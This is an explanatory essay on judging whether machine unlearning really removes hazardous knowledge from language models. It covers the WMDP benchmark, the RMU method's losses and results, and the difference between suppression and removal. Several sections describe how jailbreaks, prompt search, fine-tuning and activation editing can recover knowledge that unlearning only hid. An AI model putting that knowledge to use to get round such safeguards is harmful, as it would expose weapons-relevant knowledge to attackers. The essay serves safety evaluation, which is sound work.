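# Judging whether unlearning removes hazardous knowledge: evaluation on the WMDP benchmark

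## What the WMDP benchmark is and why unlearning is tested on it

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it loses a chosen part of what it learned and keeps the rest. Researchers first developed it to delete personal data from models. More recently, they have applied it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, hoping to remove knowledge that would help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. The usual test of success is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a public set of 3,668 four-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published the questions in *The WMDP Benchmark*, along with their own unlearning method.

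WMDP questions have four choices, so guessing gives a score of about 25%. A model that falls to this score after unlearning may have lost the knowledge, or it may still have the knowledge but be unable to use it in its answers. Most of the difficulty in judging an unlearning claim comes from telling these two cases apart.

### How a language model holds what it knows

A language model is a calculation that turns text into numbers, multiplies and adds them through a stack of layers, and produces a probability for each word (strictly, each word fragment) that might come next. The numbers the model multiplies by are its weights, or parameters. Zephyr-7B, one of the models on which Li and colleagues tested unlearning, has seven billion of them. To set the weights, a training program runs the model over an enormous amount of text, compares its prediction at each point with the word that came next,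 shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction, and repeats.

Suppose the training text says in many places that the town of Velmora holds its kite festival in March (both the town and the festival are invented). Afterwards the model completes a sentence about the festival with "March". That fact is spread across many weights, which the model also uses for other towns, other festivals and the grammar of the sentence. Unlearning is hard because a developer can't remove the fact separately, and any change to the weights that affects it is likely to affect other things the model learned.

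Activations are the numbers the model computes inside its layers as it processes a text. Unlike the weights, they change with every prompt. The activations in some middle layer may already encode "March" before the model produces any output, so a researcher with access to the model's internals can look for it there even when the written answer is wrong.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on much less data than the original training used. It changes the weights the same way, in small steps. Developers use it to turn a raw predictor of text into an assistant that follows instructions. Anyone who has a copy of the weights can also fine-tune the model, and some companies sell fine-tuning as a service to customers without giving them the weights.

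Refusal training, which Li and colleagues describe as the primary safeguard against misuse, is also a form of training on a finished model. The developer trains the model on dangerous requests paired with polite refusals, so that it learns to decline such requests. This doesn't target the knowledge itself. A model trained to refuse questions about Velmora would still have the festival in its weights, and a jailbreak (a prompt worded, or optimised by a program, to get round the refusal) might bring it out. The Center for AI Safety wrote in its launch post, *The WMDP Benchmark*, that refusal training teaches a model to suppress hazardous knowledge, while unlearning removes it from the model. Removal is the aim of unlearning, but whether a given method achieves it has to be tested.

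A developer could also leave hazardous texts out of the training data. Li and colleagues saw two limits to this. Most people who use a model have no say in what it was trained on, and an adversary may put the missing information back by fine-tuning. They liked unlearning because a company can apply it to a trained model just before giving customers access.

### From personal data to dangerous subjects

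Li and colleagues trace unlearning to a 2015 paper by Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang, *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*, and to later privacy laws such as the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018. If a person asks a company to erase their records, deleting them from the database may not be enough, because a model trained on the database may still reflect them. Most early methods therefore tried to remove particular samples or single facts. The target in these cases is well defined, since the company knows which records to remove and could, at great expense, train a new model without them.

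Later researchers tried to remove broader targets, such as harmful behaviors or concepts like gender, and Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich (2023) tried to make a language model forget the world of Harry Potter. Li and colleagues thought none of this work had shown that a method could eliminate the scientific knowledge behind malicious use. They also thought the existing tests were too artificial, because most tested whether a method could remove specific samples or a deletion set made up for the test.

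In TOFU, a widely used artificial test, researchers fine-tune a model on invented material and then try to remove that material from the model. *ICCU* (2026) points out that the hazardous knowledge in WMDP already overlaps heavily with models' original training data, so researchers can apply unlearning directly to an off-the-shelf model. This makes the test more realistic, but it also means that nobody has a list of the texts from which the model learned the material, and there is usually no otherwise identical model trained without them.

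The task also demands more generalisation. Li and colleagues did not train their method on the WMDP questions. They wanted methods that could remove a whole field of knowledge using only limited samples of it, since a developer worried about biological weapons can't list every dangerous fact in advance.

### Building the questions

In October 2023 a White House executive order called for investigating whether AI could help people develop biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber weapons. AI companies and government institutes were already working on evaluations of this risk, but Li and colleagues objected that these were private, so outside researchers could not use them to develop countermeasures, and that each covered only a few specific routes to harm. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI convened a consortium of more than twenty academic institutions,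 technical consultants and industry partners to write a public benchmark, WMDP, which cost over $200,000.

The questions and answers in a public test of dangerous knowledge could themselves teach that knowledge. To avoid this, the consortium sorted knowledge into three levels of hazard. The lowest level is general science that any student should be able to ask about. The highest is information that would directly help an attacker, which the consortium left out. WMDP's questions come from the middle level, and their answers are precursors to, closely related to, or components of the knowledge at the highest level.

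Suppose the town that holds the Velmora festival guards the recipe for the festival cake. The recipe for the plainer cake it developed from is a precursor. The unguarded recipe for a similar cake from the next valley is a neighbour, and the method for making the icing is a component. A model that knows none of these things probably doesn't know the guarded recipe either. WMDP is a proxy because it relies on the same kind of probable inference.

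To decide what to ask, academics and consultants in each subject first wrote a threat model, which describes the steps an attacker would have to take and where a language model might help. The biology threat model follows the ordinary cycle of biotechnology, from an idea through design, building and testing. The cybersecurity threat model has four stages, from gathering information about a target to keeping control of a machine after breaking in. It gives particular weight to the stage at which an attacker finds a weakness and prepares to use it, since this is often the hardest. The chemistry threat model runs from obtaining materials to deployment. The experts then wrote questions that an attacker might run into along the way. They favoured offensive knowledge over defensive because a language model that had forgotten defensive knowledge, such as biosafety protocols, would be worse at helping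 people who mean well.

At least two experts from different organisations checked every question. Experts also flagged any question they considered sensitive, based on their own view of the risks, and the authors removed flagged questions immediately. Because biology and chemistry raised the most concern, two additional experts reviewed each question in those subjects solely to judge whether it revealed too much. Outside lawyers also helped the authors assess the whole set against US export-control rules.

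Li and colleagues removed 122 biology questions that were too sensitive to publish and kept them as a private test. If WMDP is a good proxy, a model's score on the public biology questions should track its score on the private ones. They found that it did. Zephyr-7B had similar accuracy on both sets before unlearning, and again after it. This is decent evidence that the fall in score extends beyond the published questions, but it has limits. With 122 questions, chance alone can move a score by about eight percentage points either way, and the private questions came from the same experts, in the same four-choice format, as the public ones. They reported no comparable check for cybersecurity or chemistry.

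### Composition and versions

| Subject | Questions | Share of the set | Use by Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1,273 | 35% | Measurement and unlearning |
| Cybersecurity | 1,987 | 54% | Measurement and unlearning |
| Chemistry | 408 | 11% | Measurement only |

More than half of the questions are about cybersecurity, so a pooled score mostly reflects that subject, and results should be reported separately for each subject. The split has been stable, and *ICCU* reported the same three numbers in May 2026.

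Some sources still give older figures, however. The first release, in March 2024, had 4,157 questions and came with a method named CUT (Contrastive Unlearn Tuning), and the Center for AI Safety's launch post still describes that version. By the time Li and colleagues presented the work at the International Conference on Machine Learning that July, they had reduced the set to 3,668 questions and replaced CUT with RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text. Scores from the two versions are not strictly comparable because the question sets differ, and results for CUT do not apply to RMU.

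The WMDP benchmark includes chemistry questions, but its developers did not try to unlearn chemistry. They considered the questions useful for measuring hazard but were "more uncertain" whether removing the knowledge would be worth the damage to a model's general abilities. The chemistry questions therefore serve as a rough control. In the March 2024 experiments, unlearning biology and cybersecurity with CUT lowered Zephyr-7B's biology score from 65.5% to 29.3%, but its chemistry score only from 44.2% to 40.5%. The model could still answer four-choice questions on a technical subject, so a general breakdown does not explain the drop in biology.

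Unlearning could also remove useful knowledge in cybersecurity, where defenders need to understand attacks. Li and colleagues considered biology the most promising subject for unlearning because they thought some biological knowledge, such as the history of weapons programmes, has little defensive use. For knowledge that defenders do need, they proposed structured access, in which the public gets the unlearned model and a company gives the original to security professionals or virologists after checking their identity and purpose.

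### The texts that go with the questions

The WMDP benchmark comes with texts for unlearning methods to train on, as well as questions. The forget set covers the knowledge to be removed, and the retain set covers the knowledge to be kept. A method typically trains the model on both at once, changing its behaviour on the forget texts while preserving its behaviour on the retain texts. Researchers then measure the result with questions the model did not see during unlearning.

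For biology, the forget texts are papers from PubMed, the public index of biomedical literature, including the papers the experts used to write the WMDP questions. The retain texts are papers on general biology, with the forget papers and the sensitive topics filtered out. For cybersecurity, the forget texts are passages on offensive techniques found by searching GitHub, the code-sharing site. Another language model rated each passage from 0 to 10 for technical detail about attacks, and only those that scored 9 or higher were kept. The retain texts came from searches on ordinary computing topics such as databases and operating systems.

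In their own experiments, Li and colleagues used Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, instead of these subject-specific retain texts. They had found that unlearning worked better when the retain texts were very different from the forget texts. When the two were similar, the model tended to relearn from the retain texts what it was unlearning from the forget texts. The drawback of using Wikitext is that nothing in the training separates dangerous virology from introductory virology, and Li and colleagues found that their method removed too much knowledge.

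The biology forget set includes the papers that WMDP's biology questions were drawn from, so a low score on those questions shows that unlearning carries over from a paper to questions about it. The score is weaker evidence that unlearning removes hazardous biology found in neither the papers nor the questions.

Most of this material is easy to get, except for the biology forget texts. The *WMDP Benchmark* collection on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data, contains the questions, several of the text collections and a copy of Zephyr-7B after RMU. CAIS and SecureBio's form for requesting the biology texts, *Access to CAIS & SecureBio WMDP-Bio Unlearning Forget Corpora*, requires applicants to name their institutions and collaborators and to agree not to pass the papers on. For people who would rather study unlearning without hazardous material, there are also forget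 texts for economics, law and physics, drawn from openly licensed textbooks.

The questions for physics, law and economics come from MMLU, a general test of roughly 14,000 questions in 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to philosophy. MMLU is more important as the standard companion to WMDP. A method can always reach chance level on WMDP by damaging the model badly enough, so researchers report both scores and look for a drop on WMDP with little change on MMLU.

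### Gone, or hidden

Li and colleagues claimed that unlearning, as measured by a low WMDP score, would protect against jailbreaks because "even if they are jailbroken, unlearned models lack the knowledge" that a malicious user needs. If this is right, unlearning differs from refusal training because a clever prompt can't extract knowledge the model doesn't have.

*The WMDP Benchmark* focuses on models whose weights a company keeps private, so that customers see only the output. It claims much less for unlearning in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and retrain. An appendix to the March 2024 version reports that fine-tuning on cybersecurity texts restored an unlearned model's score on the cybersecurity questions, and the paper acknowledges that it does not address relearning in open-weight models. This result alone doesn't show whether the unlearning had worked. The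 fine-tuning may have taught the material again from the beginning, in which case the unlearning had removed it, or the material may have remained in the weights and needed only a little training to reappear.

Later researchers considered whether unlearning might hide knowledge without removing it. An index page for the benchmark, titled *WMDP*, lists among the papers that use it *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* and another whose title asserts that unlearning "does not make LLMs forget" under certain ways of sampling their answers. In the kite festival example, suppose one model never read about Velmora, while another read all the text about it but now has activations that turn to noise whenever the town comes up. Asked to pick the month of the festival from four options, both models guess and score 25%. Someone would have to teach the first model to answer "March", but undoing the noise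 may be enough to get that answer from the second.

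## Deciding what would count as removal, and against whom

Researchers who write that a method "removes" knowledge from a model may mean any of four results, and a model can achieve one without the others. An evaluator has to pick a standard before running any test. The evaluator also has to pick an attacker, because someone who has the weights may easily recover knowledge that a customer typing questions could not get.

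### Four standards

1. The model no longer answers. Questioned in the ordinary way, it refuses, gets things wrong or scores at chance level.
2. The model's internal representations of the material are weaker, so that someone who examines its activations finds less there than before.
3. The model behaves like one retrained from scratch without the material.
4. Restoring the knowledge takes about as much training as teaching it to a model that never had it.

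A survey by Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, arranges missing answers, weakened representations and equivalence to a retrained model as three rungs of a ladder, under the names behavioural suppression, representation-level attenuation and true forgetting. The standard based on cost fits the concern of Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, who asked whether unlearning takes information out of the weights or only makes it harder to get at. (Mostly the latter, judging by how much came back when they retrained unlearned models.)

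Hazardous knowledge is most usefully defined as removed when it is no longer in the model, so that restoring it takes about as much effort as teaching it to a model that never had it. Knowledge is suppressed when the model still holds it but no longer shows it under ordinary questioning. Anyone who has the weights and the right texts can teach almost any model almost anything, so a definition that required removal to be irreversible would be useless. At best, unlearning can force an attacker to teach the model the knowledge from scratch.

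A model can meet one standard for removal and fall far short of another. Suppose a model has read hundreds of articles about the town of Velmora and answers 90% of a set of four-choice questions about it. After unlearning, it scores 25%, which is chance level, so it meets the standard of no longer answering. A tester then fine-tunes it on new articles about Velmora, one at a time, and the score returns to 90% after three. A similar model that never read about Velmora needs 180 of the same articles, in the same order, to reach 90%. The unlearned model clearly still held most of the knowledge it seemed to have lost. If it had needed 170 articles, the developer could fairly have claimed removal. At 60, the verdict would depend on how much of a head start the evaluator would tolerate, which is a good reason to set that limit beforehand.

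"Removal" and "suppression" do not have fixed meanings. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, use "removal" for eliminating the effect of particular training data on a model and "suppression" for limiting the model's outputs, including with external filters. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, sort methods by what their designers intended. They class RMU as suppression because it steers the model's activations towards random values, but Li and colleagues, who designed RMU, describe it as removing hazardous knowledge.

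Ren and colleagues conclude from the evidence that the main family of methods meant to remove knowledge suppresses it in practice. Li and colleagues describe their own method, RMU, in two ways. After failing to read the answers from an unlearned model's activations, they wrote that RMU "does not merely mask or hide the information superficially". About a page later they allowed that, since it changes only three layers, it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

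*K-Bench* (2026) separates methods that change the weights from methods that act while the model is running, for example by corrupting the input or editing activations. The second kind can't qualify as removal, because it leaves the weights unchanged and anyone who obtains them has the original model.

### Retraining as the ideal

The oldest standard in the field is comparison with a model retrained without the deleted data. That data can't have influenced the retrained model, so researchers often call retraining the "gold standard", and they judge faster methods by how closely their results resemble the retrained model.

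Retraining a large language model from scratch to delete data takes too much computation to be practical. Engineers can reduce the work by dividing the training data into parts and saving intermediate versions of the model, so that a deletion requires retraining only what came after the affected part. Shankar and colleagues think even this takes too much computation at the scale of a language model. Other methods adjust the existing weights and come with a proof that the result is probably close to a retrained model. Bogen and colleagues point out that nearly all of these methods were developed for simpler systems, such as image classifiers, and don't carry over directly to models that write text.

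They also raise the more basic objection that retraining only excludes what a developer can find and delete beforehand, such as a particular paper on designing viruses. It can't target a general ability that the model pieces together from many texts, such as knowing how to synthesise a toxic molecule. A developer might delete every article that gives the month of the Velmora festival and train a new model on the rest. The new model is still trained on reports that the railway puts on extra trains to Velmora in March and that the town's kite makers work overtime in February, so it may well answer "March" when asked about the festival. In their own example, a model trained without any copyrighted pictures of Spiderman might still produce something that looks like him.

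An unlearned model could match a counterpart retrained without the hazardous texts and still be dangerous, or it could differ from that counterpart and be harmless, for instance if unlearning had damaged its French. Retraining is the right standard for removing a personal record, where the concern is the record's influence on the model, but it is only a rough guide for WMDP, where the concern is what the model can tell an attacker. Researchers have recently begun training models without the hazardous texts to provide at least some basis for comparison.

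### Why the order of training matters

*On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, October 2025) argues that a large class of methods can't reach the ideal in general, even for data that the developer can list. Developers train modern models in stages, first on general text and then on material such as instructions, refusals and mathematics. Two models that go through the same stages in a different order end up with different weights. An unlearning method that doesn't know the order applies the same rule to both, even though both are supposed to arrive at the same retrained model.

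They measure how far an unlearned model is from a retrained one by averaging the squared difference between their predictions over a set of *m* test inputs:

$$d(\theta_u,\theta_r)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\lVert \mathrm{Pred}(\theta_u,x_i)-\mathrm{Pred}(\theta_r,x_i)\rVert^2$$

Here θ<sub>u</sub> denotes the weights of the unlearned model and θ<sub>r</sub> those of the retrained one. The two count as equivalent if the distance is below a tolerance the evaluator chooses.

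The argument applies to what they call local methods, which change the weights using only gradients computed on the forget set. A gradient is the direction of weight change that raises the model's error on a text fastest. Ordinary training moves the weights in the opposite direction, while gradient ascent, the simplest local method, follows the gradient, in effect running training in reverse on the material to be forgotten.

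The proof concerns linear regression, a far simpler kind of model that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Yu and colleagues take one model trained on data set A and then B, and another trained on B and then A, and run gradient ascent on both with the same *k* forget examples. Let X be the table of those examples' inputs, η the size of each step, and Δ<sub>0</sub> the difference between the two models' weights at the start. The correct answers to the forget examples affect both models equally and cancel out of the difference, which after *t* steps is

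$$\Delta_t=\left(I+\tfrac{2\eta}{k}X^{\top}X\right)^{t}\Delta_0$$

where I is the matrix that leaves everything unchanged. In directions that the forget examples don't touch, the gap between the models stays as it was. In directions they do touch, every step multiplies it by a number greater than one. If that number is 1.1, a gap of 1 grows to about 117 in fifty steps. The models' predictions move apart too, and eventually they are so far apart that at most one of the models can be close to the retrained one.

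The theorem alone wouldn't much trouble practitioners, who already know that running gradient ascent for long wrecks a model, and so stop early. Yu and colleagues therefore tested short runs on real language models. They took five Llama and Qwen models of roughly 1 to 14 billion parameters and fine-tuned four copies of each on the same four data sets, which covered instructions, facts about invented authors, school mathematics and polite refusals. The copies differed only in when they were trained on the refusals. The researchers then unlearned the refusals using gradient ascent and two gentler variants of it. The copies diverged within a few steps. In the two largest models, the effect of unlearning on mathematics accuracy differed by more than 20 percentage points depending on the order of training.

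In a smaller experiment that bears more directly on suppression, they taught a model two phrasings of the same unwanted response, along with a refusal, in six different orders. They then unlearned one of the phrasings. The other phrasing survived with four of the orders and faded with two. The method and data were the same every time, so whether the forgetting extended beyond the targeted phrasing depended on the order of training.

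The conclusion assumes that the developer trained the model in stages, that the unlearning method doesn't know the order of those stages, and that it uses only gradients from the forget set. The paper sets aside methods that also use retain data, methods that prepare for unlearning during training, and methods with formal guarantees that rely on stronger assumptions. RMU uses a retain set, and Yu and colleagues cite the WMDP paper among those whose methods are "no longer purely local". Yu and colleagues did no experiments on WMDP, and the material they unlearned came from fine-tuning. Models pick up most hazardous knowledge in their original training, and Deeb and Roger found signs that knowledge from the two stages responds differently to unlearning.

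The result undermines the assumption that a method that succeeded on one model will succeed on another with a different training history, but it does not prove that unlearning must fail on WMDP. Yu and colleagues also doubt that retain data can solve the problem, because they expect the amount required to grow with the variety of what the model has to keep. A failure to match the retrained model does not mean that the knowledge is still there. Two unlearned models might have lost everything about Velmora and still differ from the retrained one, and from each other, in arithmetic.

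### What the attacker can do

Some attackers can only send prompts and read the replies, though some services also show the scores the model gave to the words it considered. An unlearning method that stops a casual user trying a few jailbreaks may not stop someone running a program that tries thousands of prompts.

Companies that sell fine-tuning give an attacker more access. The customer uploads training examples, the company trains a private copy of the model on them, and the customer queries that copy without seeing its weights. Three articles about Velmora might be all the attacker has to upload.

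An attacker who has the full weights can read the activations, edit the layers that unlearning changed, fine-tune for as long as their budget allows, and try again after every failure, with no company able to intervene. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has this access.

Shankar and colleagues define the middle category slightly differently, by what the attacker knows. Their middle attacker knows the type of model, or knows that a particular unlearning method was applied to it, and can use that information, which is public for open-weight families, to plan a small retraining attack. They judge that suppression holds only against unsophisticated questioners, that weakened representations make attacks harder for the better-informed attacker, and that only true forgetting offers any protection once the weights are available. They report that most published evaluations assume an attacker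 who can only ask questions.

### The case for unlearning last

Li and colleagues had closed services in mind and expected attackers to misuse fine-tuning as well as jailbreaks. To counter the fine-tuning threat, they propose that the company apply unlearning after a customer fine-tunes the model, which may add hazardous knowledge, and just before the customer can use the result. Nobody outside the company can then fine-tune an unlearned model, so they state that "finetuning after unlearning is not covered by our threat model".

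This is a reasonable position for a closed service. The company would have to run unlearning again for every customised model, but RMU takes fairly little compute, with a few hundred updates to three layers. Honest customers would also be affected. RMU removes harmless virology knowledge too, so a university that had fine-tuned a model to teach virology might get it back worse at the subject.

It is less certain that unlearning last works as well as unlearning once. In the fine-tuning experiment in Li and colleagues' appendix, the unlearning came first. Yu and colleagues found that, in 13 of 15 combinations of model and method, forgetting was slowest when the model had learned the material in the stage just before, which is the situation a malicious customer would create. They tested local methods on refusals, so the finding may not hold for RMU and virology, but a company relying on this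 defence should test it with the steps in the order it will use.

The critics' main reply is that many developers publish their weights. Once a model is available for download, anyone can train it further, so nobody can ensure that unlearning is the last step. Li and colleagues mostly accept this, though they claim that unlearning before release at least stops people from misusing an open-weight model "out of the box". They concede that their work will not address the risk if open models catch up with closed ones.

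A second reply applies even if the weights are never released. "Our customers can't get this knowledge out of our service" is a claim about a service, and the company can make it true with filters, account checks and unlearning as the last layer. "The model lacks this knowledge" is a claim about the weights, and whether it is true doesn't depend on who has access to them. A company that makes the second claim can't dismiss a fine-tuning test because no customer could run it. Fine-tuning is one of the better ways to find out what the weights contain, and a claim of removal has to hold up under it and every other level of access. Li and colleagues make both kinds of claim. Their threat model is about a service, but they also write that unlearned models lack the knowledge, and the threat model doesn't exempt that statement from fine-tuning tests.

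With full access to the weights, some attacks are strong enough to put an answer into a model, so it would be unfair to the developer to count every recovered answer as a failure of unlearning. Ren and colleagues describe work showing that attacks that adjust the numbers fed into the model, instead of the words, could make it produce knowledge it had never seen. If a tester gets "March" out of an unlearned model this way, that doesn't show the knowledge was still there unless the same attack fails on a model that never read about Velmora.

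### Whether suppression is enough

Ren and colleagues argue that suppression is enough in many commercial settings, where it meets the practical need if the model doesn't reproduce the knowledge "under expected usage conditions". A developer may even be right to prefer suppression to removal. They still want removal to remain a central goal of research, partly because it would teach people about how models store knowledge.

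For a closed service, the argument can be stronger than they make it. An attacker gains nothing from knowledge that stays inside the model. The company can watch for suspicious accounts, and when someone finds a prompt that extracts the knowledge, it can block that prompt for every customer the same day. Suppression may also do less damage to the model. *K-Bench* notes that methods acting while the model runs preserve its general abilities, while changing the weights risks ruining them. Above all, the company would still have to control outputs after removal. Bogen and colleagues insist that removing information from a model doesn't guarantee that it won't appear in the outputs, since the missing part may be inferable from what is left. If the company needs those controls anyway, and they work, removal adds little benefit.

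Expected usage is the weak point, because a person who wants help with a weapon won't use the service as the company expects. Ren and colleagues suggest that filtering harmful knowledge may need only suppression. Shankar and colleagues accept suppression for copyrighted text, but they argue that only true forgetting is a meaningful defence for hazardous knowledge. Much of this disagreement is about who the attacker is. Shankar and colleagues count hazardous knowledge as exposed to attackers at every level, up to those with full weights, and that part of their reasoning doesn't apply to a company that guards its weights well. They also found no method that reliably achieves true forgetting, so a company that took their advice literally could not rely on unlearning.

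Their warning that suppression holds against casual questions but fails against a determined search for prompts does apply here. Suppression is enough for a closed service if it survives that kind of search and the weights stay closed. If someone steals the weights, or the company publishes them two years later when the model is no longer worth protecting, they will still contain the suppressed knowledge.

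What a developer can claim about unlearning depends on which tests its model has passed. In *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) discuss personal data, but their reasoning also applies to hazardous knowledge. They distinguish forgetting on a particular benchmark from inaccessibility, which means that nobody can recover the information by a stated family of routes. They propose progressively harder tests, starting with the benchmark's own questions, then the same questions in other wordings, languages or scripts, and then deliberate attacks, including retraining. In their own experiment, a model that had unlearned invented facts in English passed the test in English, Spanish and Italian but failed it in Hindi script. One such failure refutes a claim of inaccessibility, which no number of passes can prove. A developer whose model has passed only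 the English multiple-choice questions can claim only that the model no longer answers those questions when asked in English in the usual way.

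## What unlearning methods change inside a model

Unlearning methods can produce the same low WMDP score by changing a model in very different ways. One method scrambles the activations that later layers depend on, another lowers the probability of particular words, and a third trains the model to write like someone new to the subject. Because each can leave different information in the weights, an evaluator should find out which method the developer used before choosing tests.

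### RMU, step by step

RMU, the method Li and colleagues published with the benchmark, fine-tunes a model based on its activations at a single layer partway through, rather than on the words it predicts.

The developer starts with two copies of the model. One stays frozen as a reference, and training changes the other. At each step the program runs a passage from the forget set and a passage from the retain set through the model and computes two losses, a loss being a number that training tries to make smaller. The forget loss is

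$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}=\mathbb{E}_{x_f\sim D_{\text{forget}}}\left[\frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t\in x_f}\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t)-c\cdot\mathbf{u}\rVert_2^2\right]$$

Here x<sub>f</sub> is a passage from the forget set D<sub>forget</sub>, L<sub>f</sub> is its length in tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads), and t is one of those tokens. M<sub>updated</sub>(t) is the list of activations that the changing copy computes for that token at the chosen layer, ℓ. The vector **u** is a list of equally many random numbers, drawn once before training and scaled to length one. The constant c sets the length of the target, c·**u**. The double bars with their small 2s stand for squared distance, which is the sum of the squared differences between two lists, and 𝔼 stands for the average over passages. The loss is small when every token of a dangerous text produces the same meaningless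 activations, c·**u**.

The retain loss has the same form, but its target is whatever the frozen copy computes for the same token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}=\mathbb{E}_{x_r\sim D_{\text{retain}}}\left[\frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t\in x_r}\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t)-M_{\text{frozen}}(t)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

Training minimises a weighted sum of the two,

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}+\alpha\cdot\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

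where α sets how much the retain loss counts.

Suppose the forget set consists of articles about Velmora, and the layer computes only two numbers per token instead of several thousand. Let **u** be (0.6, 0.8) and c be 10, so the target is (6, 8). Before training, the word "festival" in a Velmora article gives (1, 2), a squared distance of 25 + 36 = 61 from the target. Training moves it to (5.5, 7.5), which reduces the squared distance to 0.5. Training also moves the word "bread" in a retain passage from (2, 1) to (2.1, 1). That squared distance is only 0.01, but it is multiplied by α, which Li and colleagues set to 1,200 for Zephyr-7B, so it adds 12 to the total. Training can now reduce the total more by moving "bread" back than by moving "festival" closer to the target.

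Li and colleagues found that they could compute the loss at layer ℓ alone and update only that layer and the two before it, which saves a lot of memory. In those layers they changed only the MLPs, which process each token separately, and left the attention parts, which combine information from different tokens, unchanged. They chose the MLPs because they considered them to hold the model's knowledge. They set ℓ to 7 for Zephyr-7B (which has 32 layers) and Mixtral-8x7B, and to 15 for Yi-34B. To unlearn both biology and cybersecurity, they alternated updates between the two subjects.

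### Why scrambling works, and what it leaves

The earlier method, CUT, was meant to steer the model's activations on hazardous text toward a novice's. When Li and colleagues analyzed CUT, they found that the direction made no difference. The scores fell because the activations had become much larger, and later layers have trouble processing activations of unusual size. RMU keeps the increase in size but replaces the novice's direction with a random one. In Yi-34B, activations on the forget texts grew sharply after about 200 updates. On ordinary biology and computing texts, they stayed close to their original size, even though the retain loss used only Wikipedia articles.

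Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, suspected that direction matters more than size. They replaced both of RMU's squared distances with a measure of angle, which ignores size, and got better results than RMU on three of four models. But they also changed how α is set, so it's unclear which change caused the improvement.

If the forget loss reached zero, every token of a dangerous text would have identical activations at layer ℓ, and later layers would receive no information about what the text says. Training stops while the loss is still well above zero, so the activations may contain some trace of the text in addition to the large constant. This is one reason to think that altering the activations could undo RMU.

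The weights are the bigger worry, because in Zephyr-7B RMU changes the MLPs of only three layers and leaves the other 29 layers unchanged. Atil and colleagues cite research which found that models draw on early, middle and late layers at different points in a sentence when they recall facts. If the later layers of the Velmora model hold part of the link between the festival and March, RMU has left that part intact and only ensured that text about Velmora reaches those layers as noise. Li and colleagues rely on the same inference when they suggest that RMU "perhaps obfuscates" knowledge.

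The inference isn't conclusive. Three layers might happen to contain the weights that matter most, and a model that can't use its knowledge under any circumstances poses little danger. But RMU's loss measures only the activations at layer ℓ, so removing knowledge from anywhere else doesn't reduce the loss.

### The 2024 results and a later check

Li and colleagues applied RMU to three open-weight models. The table gives each model's scores before and after RMU. All scores are percentages except those for MT-Bench, a test in which GPT-4 grades a model's conversation.

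| Model | Biology | Cybersecurity | Chemistry | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 45.8 → 45.8 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 7.33 → 7.10 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 58.6 → 55.4 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 7.65 → 7.59 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 55.2 → 54.7 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 8.30 → 8.17 |

RMU lowered biology accuracy most of the way to chance in all three models, while general knowledge dropped by at most two percentage points. Chemistry, which Li and colleagues weren't trying to remove, hardly changed. On Zephyr-7B, they also tried an older method, Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), which shrinks the weights that matter more to the forget set than to the retain set. In principle, this is closer to removal than anything RMU does, but it lowered biology only to 50.2% and reduced MMLU by 17 points. However, SSD was designed for image classifiers,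 and Li and colleagues had to adapt it themselves.

Two years on, RMU looks less dependable. Atil and colleagues ran it on four models of seven to eight billion parameters, using the WMDP forget texts. They gave each model a single score that combines how little it still knows on WMDP with how much it still knows on MMLU, both measured from chance level. RMU clearly succeeded only on Mistral-7B, the model from which Zephyr-7B was made, raising its score from 0.28 to 0.40. Llama3.1-8B stayed at 0.29, Qwen2.5-7B stayed at 0.30, and Olmo3-7B rose from 0.27 to 0.28.

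Poor settings may explain much of this. Atil and colleagues report that the best value of α varies a great deal between models, and Li and colleagues had searched for good values of α, c and ℓ for each of theirs. The newer variant is no safer, since it scored 0.00 on Llama3.1-8B, which implies general knowledge at about chance level. Still, an evaluator learns very little from being told that a model "has had RMU" without also being given the settings and the model's scores before and after.

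### Gradient ascent and its bounded successors

Most other methods work on the words a model produces. The simplest, gradient ascent (training in reverse), has the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}=\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{forget}}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

where π<sub>θ</sub>(y|x) is the probability that a model with weights θ gives to the text y after the prompt x. The logarithm of a probability has no lower limit. Cutting the probability of "March" from 50% to 5% lowers the loss by 2.3. Cutting it from 0.005% to 0.0005% lowers the loss by another 2.3, although by then the model would practically never write the word anyway.

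In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) attribute what they call catastrophic collapse to the way gradient ascent keeps changing a model after it has forgotten the target examples. They show that in a simple classifier, a forgotten example still produces full-size updates, so the model can keep moving away from its starting point at a constant speed. On TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors, gradient ascent briefly improved forgetting, but then the model's general ability fell to zero and it wrote gibberish.

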